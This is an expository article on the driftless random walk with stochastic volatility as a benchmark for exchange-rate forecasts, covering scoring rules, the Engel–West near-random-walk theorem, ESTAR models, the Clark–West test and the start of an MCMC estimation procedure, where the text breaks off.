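# The random walk with stochastic volatility as a benchmark for exchange-rate and asset-price forecasts

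## What the benchmark is and how forecasts are scored against it

The random walk with stochastic volatility is a statistical model of how a price moves over time. Its forecast for the price of a currency, a share or a barrel of oil is today's price, no matter how far ahead the forecast is. It also gives a range of likely outcomes around that price, which widens in turbulent periods and narrows in calm ones. Economists use the model mainly as a benchmark. Anyone who proposes a new way of forecasting, whether from interest rates, news reports or a neural network, has to show that it does better. This has proved surprisingly hard for exchange rates ever since Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 1983 that the economic models of the time forecast no better than a random walk.

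### From prices to a model

Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the price. If $S_t$ is the price at the end of month $t$ and $s_t = \ln S_t$ is its log, the log change over the month is $y_t = s_t - s_{t-1}$. This is close to the percentage change when the move is small. If the pound goes from 1.2500 to 1.2626 dollars, for example, the log change is about 0.01, or 1%. The log change over a year is the sum of the twelve monthly log changes. Quoting pounds per dollar instead of dollars per pound changes only the sign of log changes.

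The driftless random walk is

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock with an average of zero that nobody can predict from past data. The expected log change is then zero. A pound at 1.25 dollars today gives a forecast of 1.25 for next month and 1.25 for ten years from now. (Strictly, 1.25 is the median of the future price. The mean lies a little higher, because taking exponentials stretches the upside more than the downside. With monthly shocks of about 2%, the gap after a year is roughly a quarter of one per cent.)

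The random walk with drift adds a constant average change per period, $\mu$:

$$s_t = \mu + s_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The forecast $h$ months ahead is now $s_t + h\mu$. With a drift of 0.1% a month, the forecast for the pound in a year is 1.2% higher, or 1.265 dollars. But the forecaster has to estimate $\mu$ from past data, and the effect of any error in the estimate grows in proportion to the horizon. The driftless version avoids this problem because its no-change forecast contains no estimated parameters, as *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) notes of its benchmark for the Canadian dollar.

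Neither equation gives the size of the shocks. Stochastic volatility fills that gap by letting their variance wander. In the version that Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, use as their benchmark, the shock is normal with variance $e^{g_t}$, and the log variance $g_t$ follows a random process of its own:

$$g_t = \mu_g + \phi_g\,(g_{t-1} - \mu_g) + \eta_t .$$

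Here $\mu_g$ is the long-run level of the log variance, $\phi_g$ (between −1 and 1) determines how slowly it returns to that level, and $\eta_t$ is a new shock to volatility. Suppose the pound's monthly changes normally have a standard deviation of 2%, $\phi_g$ is 0.95, and a crisis has pushed the standard deviation up to 3%. Without a new shock, next month's standard deviation is 2.94%, so volatility falls slowly. The forecaster can't observe $g_t$ directly and has to infer it from the size of past price changes.

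The random walk with stochastic volatility is called RW-SV when the drift is set to zero and RW-drift-SV when the drift is estimated. Because the shocks are symmetric around zero, adding stochastic volatility doesn't change the point forecast (the single number), only the density forecast (the full probability distribution around that number).

### Why a forecast needs a reference

A forecast error is hard to judge on its own. Missing by 2% over a month would be a good result for a cryptocurrency but a very poor one for a currency pegged to the euro. Measures of fit can also mislead. Most prices tomorrow are close to what they were today, so a model that copies the last price will appear to explain nearly all the variation in the price level. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), machine-learning models appeared to have high predictive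 power for the level of the exchange rate, but the no-change forecast had a smaller error at every horizon.

The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a model appears to beat it. Rossi's survey of the exchange-rate literature, *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013), examined studies of non-linear models that had reached conflicting results. The study with the most favourable evidence compared its models with a random walk with drift, while the two with the least favourable evidence used the driftless version. Rossi suggests that this may explain the conflict, since the random walk with drift typically forecasts worse. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) gives the usual reason for preferring the driftless version: no statistical model has systematically outperformed it, so it represents the best approach known.

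The comparison must also be out of sample, so that each forecast uses only data available before the outcome. A model with enough parameters can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. Researchers therefore set aside the later part of their data, estimate the model on the earlier part, make a forecast, move forward one period and repeat. Fan and colleagues, for instance, had 330 months of data on the pound, from January 1990 to June 2017. They used the first 130 for the initial estimates and tested the forecasts on the remaining 200.

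The researcher has to decide how much past data to use for each forecast. An expanding window keeps all of it. Hauzenberger and Huber (2018), in *Model instability in predictive exchange rate regressions*, first estimated their models on data up to December 2004 and then added one month at a time. A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest month as each new one is added. Short windows adapt faster when the economy changes, but they contain fewer observations, which makes the estimates noisier. There is no agreed length, and the studies that Rossi lists used anything from 42 to 216 observations. The choice does not affect the driftless random walk's point forecast, which requires no estimation, but RW-SV needs a window to estimate how volatility behaves.

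The benchmark also depends on which price represents the month. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* averages the daily rates within each month, whereas Fan and colleagues use the rate on the last day. A monthly average lags behind the latest price, so a no-change forecast based on averages leaves out information the forecaster already has and is easier to beat.

### Five measures on one example

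Suppose the pound starts at 1.2500 dollars and its log changes over the next three months are +1%, −2% and +3%, which take it to 1.2626, 1.2376 and 1.2753. Each month, RW-SV and a rival model each forecast the coming month's change as a normal distribution. The rival predicts the direction of the change with some success, but its spread is too narrow and never changes. The figures in the table are invented and in per cent.

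| Month | Actual change | RW-SV: mean | RW-SV: standard deviation | Rival: mean | Rival: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |

**RMSFE ratio.** The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is the square root of the average squared error, and the ratio divides the model's RMSFE by the benchmark's. RW-SV misses by 1, 2 and 3, which gives $\sqrt{14/3} = 2.16$. The rival misses by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which gives $\sqrt{8.75/3} = 1.71$. The ratio is 0.79, and because it is below one, the rival's point forecasts are more accurate than the benchmark's. Some papers, such as *Point, interval and density forecasts of exchange rates with time-varying parameter models* (Abbate and Marcellino, 2016), leave out the square root and report the ratio of mean squared errors, which would be 0.63 here.

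Researchers often run a Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether such a gap could be due to chance. The test takes the difference between the two forecasts' losses (such as squared errors) in each period and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the result is far from zero, two equally accurate forecasts would rarely produce a gap that large by chance.

**Log score.** This is the natural log of the probability density that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For a normal forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it is

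$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \ln\sigma - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

RW-SV scores −1.55, −2.21 and −2.56 in the three months, a total of −6.32. The rival scores −1.04, −2.04 and −4.04, a total of −7.13. Higher is better, so the rival loses. It was ahead after two months, but the 3% rise in the third was two and a half of its own standard deviations from its forecast, and its low score that month more than erased its lead. Statisticians often flip the sign, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) does, so that lower is better, and readers have to check which convention a table uses.

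The **log predictive density ratio (LPDR)** is the model's total log score minus the benchmark's, so positive values favour the model. Here it is −7.13 − (−6.32), or −0.82 using the unrounded totals. The exponential of −0.82 is 0.44, so the rival gave the three outcomes together 0.44 times the density that RW-SV gave them. Fan and colleagues treat an LPDR above 3, a ratio of about twenty to one, as strong support for the model. Hauzenberger and Huber call the same quantity the log predictive Bayes factor.

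**CRPS.** The continuous ranked probability score compares the forecast's cumulative distribution function $F$, which gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value, with a step that jumps from zero to one at the actual outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx .$$

Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the outcome, here percentage points. It reduces to the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number (*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, 2022). *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) gives an exact formula for normal forecasts, $\sigma\,[\,z(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - 1/\sqrt{\pi}\,]$, where $z = (y-m)/\sigma$ and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. RW-SV averages 1.25 over the three months and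 the rival 1.09, so the rival is ahead again.

Both density scores use the same six distributions, but their results differ because they penalize large misses differently. The log score falls with the square of the distance between forecast and outcome, measured in the forecast's own standard deviations, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance once the outcome is far from the forecast. Abbate and Marcellino give the log score's greater sensitivity to large misses as their reason for reporting the CRPS alongside it. Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the distribution that outcomes actually follow, so overstating or understating the spread cannot improve the average score.

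**Interval coverage** is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A 95% interval should contain about 95% of them. For a normal forecast, it runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. All three outcomes fall inside the RW-SV intervals, a coverage of 100%. The rival's interval for the third month stops at 2.46% and misses the 3% rise, so its coverage is 67%. Three months are far too few to judge either model, but over a few hundred, coverage of 67% would mean that the model badly understates its uncertainty. Coverage of 100% would also be a fault, since the intervals would be too wide to be much use. Fan and colleagues look at each tail separately, counting for example how often the outcome falls below the forecast's 5th percentile. Coverage works better for checking a model than for ranking several, because a forecaster could score about 95% by giving an infinitely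 wide interval nineteen times out of twenty and an extremely narrow one the other time.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

A forecast "twelve months ahead" can refer to two different quantities. Rossi's target is the total change from now to the horizon, $s_{t+h} - s_t$, which is the sum of the $h$ monthly changes. Fan and colleagues forecast the single-period change, $y_{t+h} = s_{t+h} - s_{t+h-1}$, which is the change in the final month alone. In the invented example, three months ahead from the start, the total change is +2% and the single-period change is +3%. The driftless random walk forecasts zero in both cases, so its errors are 2 and 3 percentage points respectively. Abbate and Marcellino forecast the level of the log price, which is equivalent to forecasting the total change: today's price is already known, so the errors are identical.

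If monthly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of 2%, the total change over $h$ months has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{h}$ per cent, which is 3.5% after three months and 6.9% after twelve. The single-period change has a standard deviation of 2% at every horizon. In Fan and colleagues' results, on data rescaled to a variance of one, the RMSFE of the RW-SV benchmark is also nearly constant, at 0.955 at one month, 0.958 at three, and 0.961 at both six and twelve. If they had forecast total changes, the twelve-month RMSFE would have been roughly three and a half times the one-month RMSFE.

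A model that beats the benchmark on the single-month change twelve months out has not necessarily forecast where the exchange rate will stand in a year. Small, steady influences also matter more for the total change over many months than for the change in one month. A drift of 0.1% a month is a twentieth of the 2% monthly standard deviation, but over a year it adds up to 1.2%, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the total change.

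### How the two halves came together

The benchmark's driftless forecast and its changing volatility have separate origins. Rossi's survey concludes that the toughest benchmark "is the random walk without drift", and her VoxEU column repeats the sentence. This conclusion concerns point forecasts, which she evaluates by root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE). Her equation for the benchmark sets the expected change to zero and does not specify a variance. She mentions density forecasts only as one of several other things a researcher might evaluate, and does not mention stochastic volatility.

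Point forecasts can be compared without specifying a spread for the random walk, but a log score or a CRPS requires one, and a careless choice makes the benchmark easy to beat. In forecasting nine currencies against the US dollar, Abbate and Marcellino gave the random walk a standard deviation that they re-estimated each month. One month ahead, its 68% intervals contained the outcome 100% of the time for all nine currencies, compared with 69% to 73% for a model with time-varying volatility. The lack of changing volatility can hardly be the whole explanation, because coverage for a constant-parameter model was between 67% and 80%. The random walk's intervals were far too wide, and every rival beat it on the log score, although none systematically beat it on point forecasts.

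A win of that kind may mean only that the rival models the variance better. Similarly, Hauzenberger and Huber found that their non-linear models' gains in density forecasting came mainly from a more flexible variance. To test whether interest rates or prices help to forecast a currency, a researcher therefore needs a benchmark that already models the spread well. Some authors had moved toward such a benchmark by other means. *Can the Random Walk Model be Beaten in Out-Of-Sample Density Forecasts?* includes a random walk with GARCH errors, in which the variance is a fixed function of past shocks and variances, with no random shock of its own.

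Fan and colleagues write that they "augment" the random walk with stochastic volatility to reflect current practice in empirical macroeconomics, which is a fair description. They also state that, as Rossi pointed out, "the RW-SV is the toughest benchmark to beat", but this goes further than Rossi did. Her verdict on the driftless random walk carries over to RW-SV for point forecasts, because stochastic volatility leaves the point forecast, and therefore the RMSFE, unchanged. Her survey offers no evidence on how RW-SV performs on the log score, the CRPS or coverage. RW-SV is a sensible benchmark for density forecasts, but showing that it is the toughest one would require evidence from density forecast comparisons.

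## Why theory expects price changes to be hard to predict

Engel and West (2004) argue in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* that, under plausible conditions, the standard models imply an exchange rate that is almost a random walk. Even the correct model would then forecast only slightly better than today's price, so the success of the driftless random walk doesn't show that the models are wrong. Many economists had taken it as evidence against them because they expected a forecaster who knows the economic conditions driving a currency's price to do better than one who assumes no change.

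### How expectations remove predictability

A currency is an asset, and its price today depends partly on what traders expect it to be worth tomorrow. Engel and West work with models of the form

$$s_t = (1-b)\,f_t + b\,E_t[s_{t+1}] ,$$

where $f_t$ combines the fundamentals into one number, $E_t$ is the expectation given everything known at time $t$, and $b$, the discount factor, is a number between zero and one that sets the weight on the expected future price.

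One way to derive this equation starts from the demand for money. People hold less money when interest rates are high, because cash earns no interest. Suppose this response has the same strength, $\alpha$, in the United States and Britain. Suppose also that goods cost the same in both countries once converted at the exchange rate, and that the gap between US and British interest rates equals the expected rise in the pound. Then $f_t = s_t - \alpha(E_t[s_{t+1}] - s_t)$, where $f_t$ is the US money supply relative to the British one, less an allowance for relative output. Solving for $s_t$ gives the equation above with $b = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

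The expected price next period depends in turn on the fundamentals of that period and the price expected after it. Substituting forward, and ruling out bubbles in which a price rises only because traders expect it to keep rising, gives

$$s_t = (1-b)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} b^j\,E_t[f_{t+j}] .$$

With quarterly data and $b = 0.97$, today's fundamentals have a weight of 3%. More than half of the weight falls on fundamentals at least five and a half years ahead.

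Now suppose that growth in the fundamentals is itself predictable. Let its change follow a first-order autoregression, $\Delta f_t = k\,\Delta f_{t-1} + u_t$, so that a fraction $k$ of last quarter's growth carries over and $u_t$ is news. Traders who know this can work out every future value in the sum, which simplifies to

$$s_t = f_t + \frac{bk}{1-bk}\,\Delta f_t .$$

Subtracting the same expression for the previous quarter, and replacing $\Delta f_t$ with $k\,\Delta f_{t-1} + u_t$, gives the change in the log price:

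$$y_t = \frac{k(1-b)}{1-bk}\,\Delta f_{t-1} + \frac{1}{1-bk}\,u_t .$$

*Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2008) illustrates the theorem with this formula. A forecaster can predict the first term but not the second, which is the news term. The first term contains the factor $1-b$, so it vanishes as $b$ approaches one, leaving only the news term.

With $b = 0.97$ and $k = 0.5$, the weight on last quarter's growth is $0.015/0.515$, or about 0.03, and the weight on the news is 1.94. The variance of $\Delta f$ is $1/(1-k^2) = 1.33$ times the variance of the news. In units of the news variance, the predictable part of the price change has a variance of $0.0291^2 \times 1.33 = 0.0011$ and the unpredictable part has a variance of $1.94^2 = 3.77$. About 0.03% of the variance of the price change is therefore predictable. The table gives the same calculation for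 other discount factors.

| Discount factor $b$ | Weight on last quarter's growth | Predictable share of the variance of price changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03% |

Suppose the relative US money supply unexpectedly rises by 1%. Traders expect it to grow by a further 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, until it is 2% higher. The pound rises by 1.94% at once, leaving only 0.06% for all later quarters. A forecaster who knew the model perfectly would achieve an RMSFE ratio of 0.9998 against the driftless random walk.

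No available data set is long enough to detect an effect that small. Engel and West calculate that with $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, successive price changes have a correlation of 0.27, and detecting it takes about 55 quarters of data. With $b = 0.9$, the correlation falls to 0.05, and detecting it takes about 1,600 quarters, or 400 years. By the same rule of thumb, detecting the effect of last quarter's growth when $b = 0.97$ would take about 13,000 quarters.

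### Conditions and objections

More generally, the theorem states that as the discount factor approaches one, the price change becomes uncorrelated with anything known in the previous period. It requires fundamentals to have a unit root, meaning that part of each shock to their level is permanent. The fundamentals need not be random walks themselves. If they had to be, the result would be trivial.

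Engel and West generally could not reject a unit root in relative money supplies, prices, interest rates and output for the United States and the other six G7 countries. The result does not require an exact unit root. When they instead assumed shocks that keep 90% to 99% of their effect each quarter, the correlations between price changes and past information stayed between −0.05 and 0.05 for discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95. Published estimates of how money demand responds to interest rates imply a quarterly discount factor of 0.97 to 0.98. A different model, in which central banks raise interest rates when their currency weakens, gives 0.978 to 0.988 for Japan and Germany.

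The risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding the riskier currency, is harder to fit into the theorem. It enters the price equation with weight $b$ instead of $1-b$, so a discount factor near one doesn't shrink it. If the premium has no unit root, the theorem's conditions fail, and price changes could be predictable as the premium returns to normal. Engel and West accept that theory points to a premium without a unit root, but they suggest that it returns to normal slowly enough for the exchange rate to stay close to a random walk. Engel and colleagues consider this a critical practical question because economists do not observe the premium and have no agreed model of it.

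Another objection is that the theorem takes the behaviour of the fundamentals as given, although a different discount factor might change that behaviour. Engel and colleagues checked this in Rudiger Dornbusch's 1976 model, which is known for its predictable exchange rate. Goods prices in the model adjust slowly, so a monetary expansion makes the currency fall too far and then recover. With $\alpha = 10$ and a quarter of the price gap closing each quarter, the predictable recovery explains only about 1.2% of the variance of quarterly exchange-rate changes. For total changes over longer horizons, the share peaks at 2.7% after six quarters and falls to 1.8% after sixteen, because unpredictable shocks accumulate faster than the recovery proceeds.

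Economists still dispute whether the argument holds in models of the whole economy. Nason and Rogers (2008), in another paper with the main title *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, extended the result to a standard general equilibrium model, in which households' and firms' decisions determine the fundamentals. Kano, in a third paper with that title, objects that in a standard two-country model a discount factor of one implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data. This casts doubt on whether the limit describes a real economy, though the algebra still holds.

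The theorem also does not fully explain the original 1983 result. Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models the actual future values of the fundamentals rather than forecasts, and the random walk still predicted exchange rates better. Engel and colleagues reply that the result of this test depends on how the model is written. They rearranged a monetary model so that the forward exchange rate, the price agreed today for a later exchange, was one of the explanatory variables. With $\alpha = 10$, the variance of the model's errors fell by a factor of 121, although the economics had not changed. This is a good reason to distrust that test, but it doesn't show that the models are right.

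A near-random walk is weak evidence for any theory, since a currency unconnected to the economy could behave the same way. Engel and West acknowledge that unobserved influences that are themselves close to random walks could also produce it, and their companion paper, *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models*, allows for both explanations. They therefore looked for a prediction that the models make. If exchange rates reflect expected fundamentals, past exchange-rate changes should help forecast fundamentals.

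They ran 36 tests on quarterly data from 1974 to 2001, covering six currencies against the dollar and six measures of fundamentals. Exchange rates helped to predict fundamentals in nine tests at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about two. Fundamentals helped to predict exchange rates in one test. This contrast modestly supports the theory, but it was much weaker after mid-1990, when fundamentals also predicted exchange rates in nine tests. There are also other explanations for it. For example, a weaker currency raises import prices after a delay, so the exchange rate would predict inflation in almost any model.

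### Market efficiency allows for drift

If markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect all available information, there are no predictable excess profits, but price changes can still be predictable. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't justify the random walk, although people often cite it as the reason.

Suppose one-year interest rates are 5% in the United States and 3% in Britain, and the pound costs 1.25 dollars. If traders expected that price to hold, they could borrow pounds, convert them to dollars, lend the dollars and expect to earn about 2% without using their own money. The expected profit disappears only if they expect the pound to rise to about 1.274 dollars over the year. This condition, called uncovered interest parity, implies a drift equal to the difference in interest rates. That drift changes whenever the difference does, whereas the random walk with drift assumes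 a constant one.

Interest parity can hold even when the price is almost a random walk. In the worked example, the interest gap is exactly the predictable part of the next price change. A regression of price changes on the previous quarter's interest gap would have a true coefficient of one, as interest parity requires, but would explain only 0.03% of the variance. A trend in the fundamentals also makes the price drift. If US money grows 0.5% a quarter faster than British money on average, the model implies that the pound rises 0.5% a quarter on average.

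Actual exchange rates do not follow interest parity closely. Rossi finds the evidence unfavourable in and out of sample, apart from somewhat better results at short horizons in a few studies. She also warns against reading Meese and Rogoff's result as proof that markets are efficient. The deviations could come from a risk premium or mistaken expectations. West's *Econometric Analysis of Present Value Models* shows that a discount factor near one also makes estimates of the relation between spot and forward rates imprecise, so these regressions may be less informative than they seem. For the driftless random walk to be exactly right, the risk premium would have to cancel the interest gap in every period, and market efficiency gives no reason to expect this.

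Shares show the role of risk more clearly. Few people would hold them without expecting to earn more than a savings account pays. If investors require 7% a year and dividends provide 2%, the price has to rise by about 5% a year on average. The usual benchmark for share returns is therefore a constant expected return, as *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) notes. So theory often favours some drift, but whether a forecaster can estimate it well enough to benefit depends on the horizon.

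### A pull that strengthens with distance

In Engel and West's account, the price adjusts almost immediately to any news about the future. *Why is it so Difficult to Beat the Random Walk Forecast* (Kilian and Taylor, 2001) offers an explanation in which the price can stay far from its fundamental value for years.

They divide the market into noise traders, who act on tips and chart patterns, and arbitrageurs, who form rational expectations. Arbitrageurs could push the price back toward its fundamental value, but they do not know exactly what it is. If it is about one dollar per euro, they may be unable to tell whether 0.95 or 1.05 is closer to it and will hesitate to bet against either price. At 0.70, nearly all of them agree that the euro is too cheap, and they buy. Even then the bet is risky, since noise traders may push the price further away before it recovers, and many arbitrageurs pay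 borrowing fees or have to show results quickly. Noise traders therefore dominate near the fundamental value, and arbitrageurs become more important as the gap grows.

Kilian and Taylor express this idea with an exponential smooth transition autoregressive (ESTAR) model. Let $z_t$ be the log deviation of the exchange rate from the level that relative consumer prices imply, measured around its average. Then

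$$z_t = \exp\!\Big(\gamma\sum_{d=1}^{5} z_{t-d}^2\Big)\,\big[\phi z_{t-1} + (1-\phi) z_{t-2}\big] + u_t , \qquad \gamma < 0 .$$

The exponential factor equals one when the last five deviations are zero, so nothing pulls the rate back and shocks accumulate. The factor shrinks toward zero as the deviations grow. The simulations use $\gamma = -0.7$ and quarterly shocks with a standard deviation of 5%. If the currency has been 5% too high for five quarters, the factor is 0.991, and the expected correction over the next quarter is 0.04 percentage points. If it has been 20% too high, the correction is 2.6 points, and at 40% it is 17 points. The 0.04-point correction is negligible next to an ordinary shock, and the 17-point correction is more than three times the size of one.

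They estimated the model for seven currencies against the dollar, using quarterly data from 1973 to 2000. Half of a 20% shock disappeared within four or five quarters, while half of a 1% shock took three to four years. In simulations with known parameters and constant fundamentals, the model's RMSFE was 6% lower than the random walk's one quarter ahead and 22% lower sixteen quarters ahead. This is far more long-run predictability than the Dornbusch example allows. However, a real forecaster would also have to estimate the parameters and forecast the fundamentals.

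The published version, *Why is it difficult to beat the random walk forecast* (Kilian and Taylor, 2003), reports strong evidence of predictability at horizons of two to three years but not at shorter ones. These results came from fitting the whole sample. When Kilian and Taylor simulated real-time forecasting in the working paper, they could not show that their forecasts were significantly better than the random walk. They attribute this partly to a shortage of informative data, since the pull is visible only after large departures, which are rare in a few decades of floating exchange rates. Their simulations also show that out-of-sample tests often miss this kind of predictability in samples of that length.

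The failure in real time could also mean that the nonlinear model is wrong. Buncic (2011), in *Understanding forecast failure of ESTAR models of real exchange rates*, tested an earlier ESTAR model on four price-adjusted exchange rates over nearly twelve years. The model did no better than a simple linear autoregression at any horizon from 1 to 22 steps, for either point or density forecasts. Buncic also found that the nonlinearity in the point forecasts faded as the horizon grew, which undermines the case that it helps most at long horizons. These results are evidence against a pull that strengthens with distance. They leave open whether exchange rates return to fundamentals at all, because a linear autoregression can also pull the rate back toward an average. Buncic (2017), in *Identification and Estimation issues in Exponential Smooth Transition Autoregressive Models*, also argues that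 the exponential function is poorly suited to separating the two kinds of behaviour.

### How a true model can lose

A model may forecast worse than the random walk even when a predictor it uses carries information. The driftless random walk is a special case of many models that compete with it, because they also forecast no change when all their coefficients are zero. Statisticians say that the random walk is nested in these models. For instance, the larger model that Fan and colleagues propose reduces to a random walk when its only predictor is a constant with a fixed coefficient.

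Clark and West start with the case where the larger model's extra coefficients are zero. The random walk correctly sets them to zero, but the larger model has to estimate them from a limited sample and gets small non-zero values, which add noise to its forecasts. Its mean squared error is therefore higher on average, although the two models would be equally accurate if the forecaster knew the true coefficients.

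The same problem arises when the true coefficient is small but not zero. In a simple regression, estimating one coefficient from $R$ observations raises the mean squared error by a proportion of about $1/R$, while including the predictor lowers it by roughly the share of the variance that the predictor explains. With 110 quarters of data, the increase is about 0.9%. The reduction in the worked Engel–West example is 0.03%, so the true model with an estimated coefficient would forecast less accurately than the random walk until the forecaster had more than 3,000 quarters of data. In the Dornbusch example, where the reduction is 1.2%, the two effects would cancel out at about 83 quarters, or 21 years.

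A standard comparison of squared errors is therefore biased in favour of the random walk if its purpose is to find out whether the predictor contains information. Clark and West correct for this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's mean squared error. If $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the forecasts of the benchmark and the larger model, they calculate for each period

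$$(y-\hat y_1)^2 - \big[(y-\hat y_2)^2 - (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\big]$$

and test whether the average is above zero. Against the driftless random walk, $\hat y_1$ is zero and the expression reduces to $2y\hat y_2$. The test then asks whether the model's forecasts tend to have the same sign as the actual changes, giving more weight to large forecasts and large changes.

In the earlier example, the actual changes were +1%, −2% and +3%. If a model had forecast +3%, +2% and +2%, its mean squared error would be 7.0, against 4.7 for the driftless random walk. After the adjustment, the model would be ahead by 3.3, because its forecasts were too large but mostly in the right direction. Three observations are too few to draw a conclusion from, but with enough of them, a researcher divides the average adjusted difference by its standard error and rejects the random walk at the 5% level if the result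 exceeds 1.645.

Clark and West checked the method in 48 sets of simulations in which the smaller model was true. A test at the 10% level should then reject that model 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was about 8% with the adjustment and below 1% without it, so unadjusted tests reject the benchmark far too rarely.

A significant Clark–West result means that the predictor would help someone who knew its true coefficient. It doesn't mean that the forecasts made with an estimated coefficient were more accurate, so a study can report a significant result together with an RMSFE ratio above one. The ratio matters to someone making decisions with the forecasts, while the adjusted test is more informative for an economist who wants to know whether interest rates affect the pound.

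### Predictable size, unpredictable direction

All these arguments concern the expected price change, not how large the actual change will be. In the worked example, the unpredictable part of the price change is 1.94 times the news about fundamentals. The news averages zero given past information, but it may be larger in some periods than in others. If quarters with big surprises tend to follow one another, then after one such quarter a forecaster can tell that the next price change will probably be large, without knowing its sign.

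In a simple example, a price moves by 1% in calm months and 3% in turbulent ones, and a coin toss decides the direction. Each month has a 90% chance of being the same type as the month before. The expected change is always zero, but the standard deviation of next month's change is 2.9% after a turbulent month and 1.3% after a calm one. RW-SV has the same structure, except that its volatility moves gradually instead of jumping between two levels.

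Trading tends to make the direction of price changes hard to predict, but not their size. If traders know that the pound will rise, they buy it until the expected profit is gone. If they know only that it will move a lot, they have no reason to buy rather than sell. They could buy options, which are worth more when large moves are likely, but this raises the price of options and doesn't stop the pound from moving.

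If investors demand a higher expected return when volatility is high, a forecast of volatility also contains a little information about the direction of price changes. RW-SV leaves out this link.

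## How stochastic volatility turns a no-change forecast into a distribution

RW-SV produces each price change by multiplying a standard normal shock, $z_t$, by the current standard deviation, $e^{g_t/2}$:

$$y_t = e^{g_t/2}\,z_t , \qquad g_t = \mu_g + \phi_g\,(g_{t-1}-\mu_g) + \eta_t , \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\sigma_g^2) .$$

The two shocks, $z_t$ and $\eta_t$, are independent. Because $g_t$ is the log variance, the variance is positive whatever value $g_t$ takes.

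If the long-run level $e^{\mu_g/2}$ is 2%, the standard deviation is above 2% half the time. With monthly data and a persistence of $\phi_g = 0.95$, half the gap between the log variance and its average closes in about 13.5 months, compared with about three months when $\phi_g = 0.8$. The last parameter, $\sigma_g$, is the size of a typical volatility shock. When it is 0.2, such a shock raises or lowers the standard deviation by about 10%. If $\sigma_g$ were zero, volatility would settle at its long-run level and the model would become a random walk with constant variance.

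In *Stochastic Volatility*, Kim, Shephard and Chib (1998) estimated the model on daily changes in four currencies against the dollar in the early 1980s. The half-lives in the last column follow from their estimates of $\phi_g$.

| Currency | Typical daily standard deviation | $\phi_g$ | $\sigma_g$ | Half-life of a volatility shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pound | 0.65% | 0.978 | 0.158 | 30 trading days |
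| German mark | 0.65% | 0.965 | 0.158 | 20 trading days |
| Yen | 0.54% | 0.980 | 0.125 | 34 trading days |
| Swiss franc | 0.71% | 0.953 | 0.207 | 14 trading days |

Volatility shocks fade more slowly in estimates from longer samples. Iseringhausen (2018), in *The Time-Varying Asymmetry of Exchange Rate Returns*, used daily data from 1977 to 2017, and his estimates imply half-lives of about two months for the yen and eight for the Australian dollar. His models also allow for occasional extreme price changes when volatility is normal, so one extreme day does not have to imply a short burst of high volatility.

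### Estimating a volatility that nobody observes

For most models, a researcher can write down the likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data for given parameter values, and search for the values that make it largest. In RW-SV, the density of each price change depends on that period's volatility, which is unknown. The likelihood is therefore an average over every path that volatility could have taken:

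$$f(y \mid \theta) = \int f(y \mid g)\, f(g \mid \theta)\, dg ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the three parameters. The integral has one dimension for each observation, so the 946 days in the pound sample require a 946-dimensional integral, and no formula exists for it.

The usual way round this starts by squaring the price changes and taking logs:

$$\ln y_t^2 = g_t + \ln z_t^2 .$$

The log variance is now added to a noise term. If that noise were normal, the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, would solve the problem. But the noise is far from normal, and its distribution has a long left tail. A large shock of $z_t = 3$ gives $\ln z_t^2 = 2.2$, while a tiny shock of 0.01 gives −9.2. Kim and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which treated the noise as normal, gives poor estimates in small samples.

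They replaced the noise distribution with a mixture of seven normal distributions. The one with the largest weight, 34%, has a mean of −0.65, near the centre. Another, with a weight of only 0.7% and a mean of −11.4, covers months in which the price hardly moves. Because the distribution of $\ln z_t^2$ has no unknown parameters, the same weights, means and variances work for any price series. *Stochastic volatility with leverage* (Omori, Chib and colleagues, 2007) increased the number of normals to ten, which gives a closer fit. Both groups add a very small constant to $y_t^2$ before taking logs, because the log of zero is undefined.

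If the researcher knew which of the normals each month's noise came from, the whole model would be linear and normal. The estimation method, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, therefore treats these labels as further unknowns and draws each group of unknowns in turn:

1. Choose starting values for the labels and the parameters.
2. Given the labels and parameters, draw a complete path of log variances from the first month to the last.
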